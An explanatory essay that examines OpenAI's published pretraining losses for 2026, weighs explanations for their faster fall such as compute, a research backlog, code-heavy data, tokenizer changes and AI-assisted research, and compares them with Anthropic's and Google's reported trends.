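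## The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

For most of 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly through training done after pretraining, as the nearly equal pretraining losses of GPT-4o and o3 suggest. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again, according to losses that OpenAI published on 22 November. OpenAI said almost nothing about the compute, text or methods behind them, so people have attributed the faster improvement to each of these and to help from AI systems.

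### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of OpenAI's models before post-training, measured on code from the company's own codebase that OpenAI had kept out of training. He wants AI companies to agree on loss thresholds and to cross each one only when they can monitor models of that strength.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the rest.

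| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next tokens. The rise from 40% to 47% compounds over successive tokens, so GPT-6.2 Astra gives a typical run of ten tokens about four times the probability that GPT-4o gave it. Used as a compressor, it would need about 16% fewer bits than GPT-4o to store the same code. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further leaps between 0.70 and 0.68.

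Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses by model release date, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is uncertain because it depends on a handful of recent models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken about six and a half years.

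### Why a scaling law predicts a slowdown

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by slightly less each year. In the law that OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Starting from a loss of 0.91, the first tenfold increase lowers it by 0.10, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.08. If some of the loss is unavoidable, the falls usually shrink faster.

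For the loss to fall faster, effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and text) has to grow faster than before. Under the 2020 scaling law, effective compute must grow about 1.6-fold a year for the loss to fall by 0.022 a year, and about 45-fold for it to fall by 0.156. The whole drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra needs about 30 times the effective compute. These numbers are very rough, because OpenAI fitted the law to web text and to models far smaller than today's. OpenAI could have reached a factor of 30 with 30 times the compute, or with 5 times the compute and a 6-fold gain from better methods and text, so the loss curve alone can't show how much of the fall came from compute.

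### Whether the break is real

According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out test set is small. A small test set makes each loss noisier, but noise would have to push several recent models in the same direction to produce a break this large. However, a test set drawn from one company's code could also be biased towards whatever changed in 2026.

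The published figures may also not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary at GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. Suppose a file is 300 tokens long under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss on it is 0.91, for a total of 273. If the new tokenizer cuts the file into 270 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the average rises to 1.01.

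A tokenizer switch like that would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early slope too shallow and the sevenfold ratio too high. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Kaplan lists other choices that change the loss without making the finished model better or worse. They include how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, whether it adds secondary training objectives, and whether the test text is formatted like the training text. He raises them because a company could use them to get under a limit, but a change of procedure in early 2026 made for innocent reasons would also bend the curve. Even so, it is unlikely that the whole fall is an artefact, since OpenAI's models also became much more capable over the year.

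### A bigger run and two years of saved-up research

The explanation that best fits the dates came from gw, a forum user, who argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then succeeded around March 2026 with a model known internally as Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and had many new chips that it hadn't yet used for a large run. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more step up in scale.

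gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The flat part of the curve supports the backlog explanation. thezvi points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. A backlog also produces a steep fall without any change in the pace of invention. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is less than twice METR's slow rate and about a quarter of its fast rate.

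GPT-4.5 is hard to explain if size alone drives the fall in loss. OpenAI released this larger model in early 2025, in the middle of the supposed gap, and its loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's. By thezvi's reading of the graph, GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5's loss. Most of the fall came after GPT-5.5, so either OpenAI then increased compute by much more than it had for GPT-4.5, or it had learned to use compute better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That fits gw's account, though companies tend to write such things about every launch.

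If the faster fall in 2026 is a catch-up on a backlog, it has to end. Starting from the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased model, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the 2026 rate, compared with about a year and a half at the old rate. If the steep fall continued well into 2027, a backlog would become a poor explanation.

### Doing more with the same compute

The strongest support for better compute efficiency comes from Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less (reported by 机器之心). That ceiling is about 300 times GPT-3's training compute, but it leaves little room for enormous growth in a single run.

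Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. His claim is about the size of the final run, so it doesn't imply that a company with few chips could keep up. By "algorithmic progress" he probably also means better training text, as most of the literature does.

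Anthropic has an interest in the point because it has been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and models that stay under the current threshold help its case. OpenAI has published no such figure, and its models could have improved in a different way.

### More code in the mix

In an experiment by Patel and Han, newer text saved more compute than newer recipes, which makes better text a plausible cause of the faster fall in loss. Their models were tiny and their corpora stopped at 2025, so the experiment doesn't directly test what happened in 2026.

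OpenAI measures the loss on code, so training on a larger share of code, or on code more like OpenAI's own, would lower the loss even if the model became no better at predicting anything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work "like figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". Magic's savings were large on computer science papers and smaller on mathematics papers, which suggests that such gains can be uneven across subjects.

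In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, however, Ivanov compared loss with capability in models whose parameters anyone can download. The results hardly changed whether he measured the loss on code, web text or other training data. This suggests that loss on code is a fair stand-in for loss in general, at least among open models. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this holds for GPT-6.2 Astra.

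### Whether AI sped up the research

AI systems might have helped to find better methods or better text, which would count as software progress. The timing suggests this, since AI agents became much better at research tasks during 2026. But Pachocki, who has every reason to advertise such an effect, says only that an avalanche of advances in pretraining like the recent one in mathematics is conceivable "as soon as 2027".

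The AI-help hypothesis is difficult to distinguish from gw's backlog because both would produce the same loss curve. Suppose OpenAI adopted twenty improvements in the spring of 2026. The backlog explains the break if OpenAI's researchers had found them one at a time since 2024 but lacked a large run to put them in. AI help explains it if agents found most of them in the preceding three months.

### What Anthropic and Google reported

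Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains. 机器之心 places the release of Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic announced the model on 9 November, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". These are some of the losses that the outlet lists, with that date corrected:

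| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, and it does look steep next to the flat stretch of 2024 and early 2025. Over the whole period, however, the loss of released models fell at a nearly constant rate, by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Ending with the unreleased November model instead roughly doubles the 2026 rate, to 0.043. This overstates the 2026 rate, because companies finish training a model some time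 before they release it, so an unreleased model gets an earlier date than a released one would.

METR's sevenfold figure for OpenAI covers only released models, and the matching figure for Anthropic is about 1.1. Both companies had cheaper chips and better AI agents, so either should have changed both trends. The difference is therefore evidence for a cause specific to OpenAI, such as a long failure to scale up followed by a recovery. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect common to both companies, which Anthropic's unreleased models may show.

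Google hasn't published a loss curve, but it has discussed its capability scores, and it gives compute more credit than Anthropic does. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Google's statements don't quite agree, though. The News International (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

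### Why capability indexes show no matching break

Scores on tests of capability rose on roughly their existing trend, although they might have been expected to jump if pretraining sped up sevenfold. The Epoch Capabilities Index had started rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat.

Comparing OpenAI's models gives a rough idea of the size of the mismatch. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index (137 against 127). At that rate, the fall of 0.141 in loss between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. The score rose by 27, from 149 to 176, even though OpenAI had presumably improved its reinforcement learning as well. The rate is uncertain because it comes from one pair of models, and a point may not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

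One possible explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR suggested this in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Loss measures how well a model guesses the next token without reasoning first, whereas most capability tests let it write at length before it answers. If a newer model gains less from writing more, its stronger pretraining will raise its scores by less than the loss implies. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note has had less review than its usual reports.

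Some of OpenAI's observations fit this. It says that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, can solve problems with fewer written steps, and that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. A test that scores only the final answer doesn't measure how many steps a model took to reach it.

Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so a better model can't gain much on either. This is partly why Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary tests.

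Capability also depends on more than the loss. Anthropic's three Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on its index. Among open models, Ivanov estimates that capability at a fixed loss rises 52% as fast as the capability of the best models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure this holds for companies like OpenAI. If it does, a faster fall in loss speeds up only part of the progress the indexes measure.

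### The figures that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing number is the training compute of each model. Raschka asked for OpenAI's graph with FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If GPT-6.2 Astra took about 30 times the compute of GPT-4o, the old scaling law would account for the fall without any better software. If it took three times the compute of GPT-4o, better methods and training text would have to account for about a tenfold gain. Parameter and token counts would also help show whether part of the gain came from a better division of compute between model size and training tokens.

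Knowing the training compute isn't enough to separate the effect of methods from the effect of text. To do that, OpenAI would have to train models of modest size with its 2024 recipe on its 2026 text, and with its 2026 recipe on its 2024 text. Patel and Han made this kind of comparison with public recipes and corpora. Measuring the loss on several kinds of text would show whether the gain was mostly on code, and measuring it per character rather than per token would remove the tokenizer problem.

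Outsiders would need a record of when OpenAI found each improvement, and who or what found it, to tell how much came from a backlog of human research and how much from AI help. OpenAI must have most of that record in its logs.
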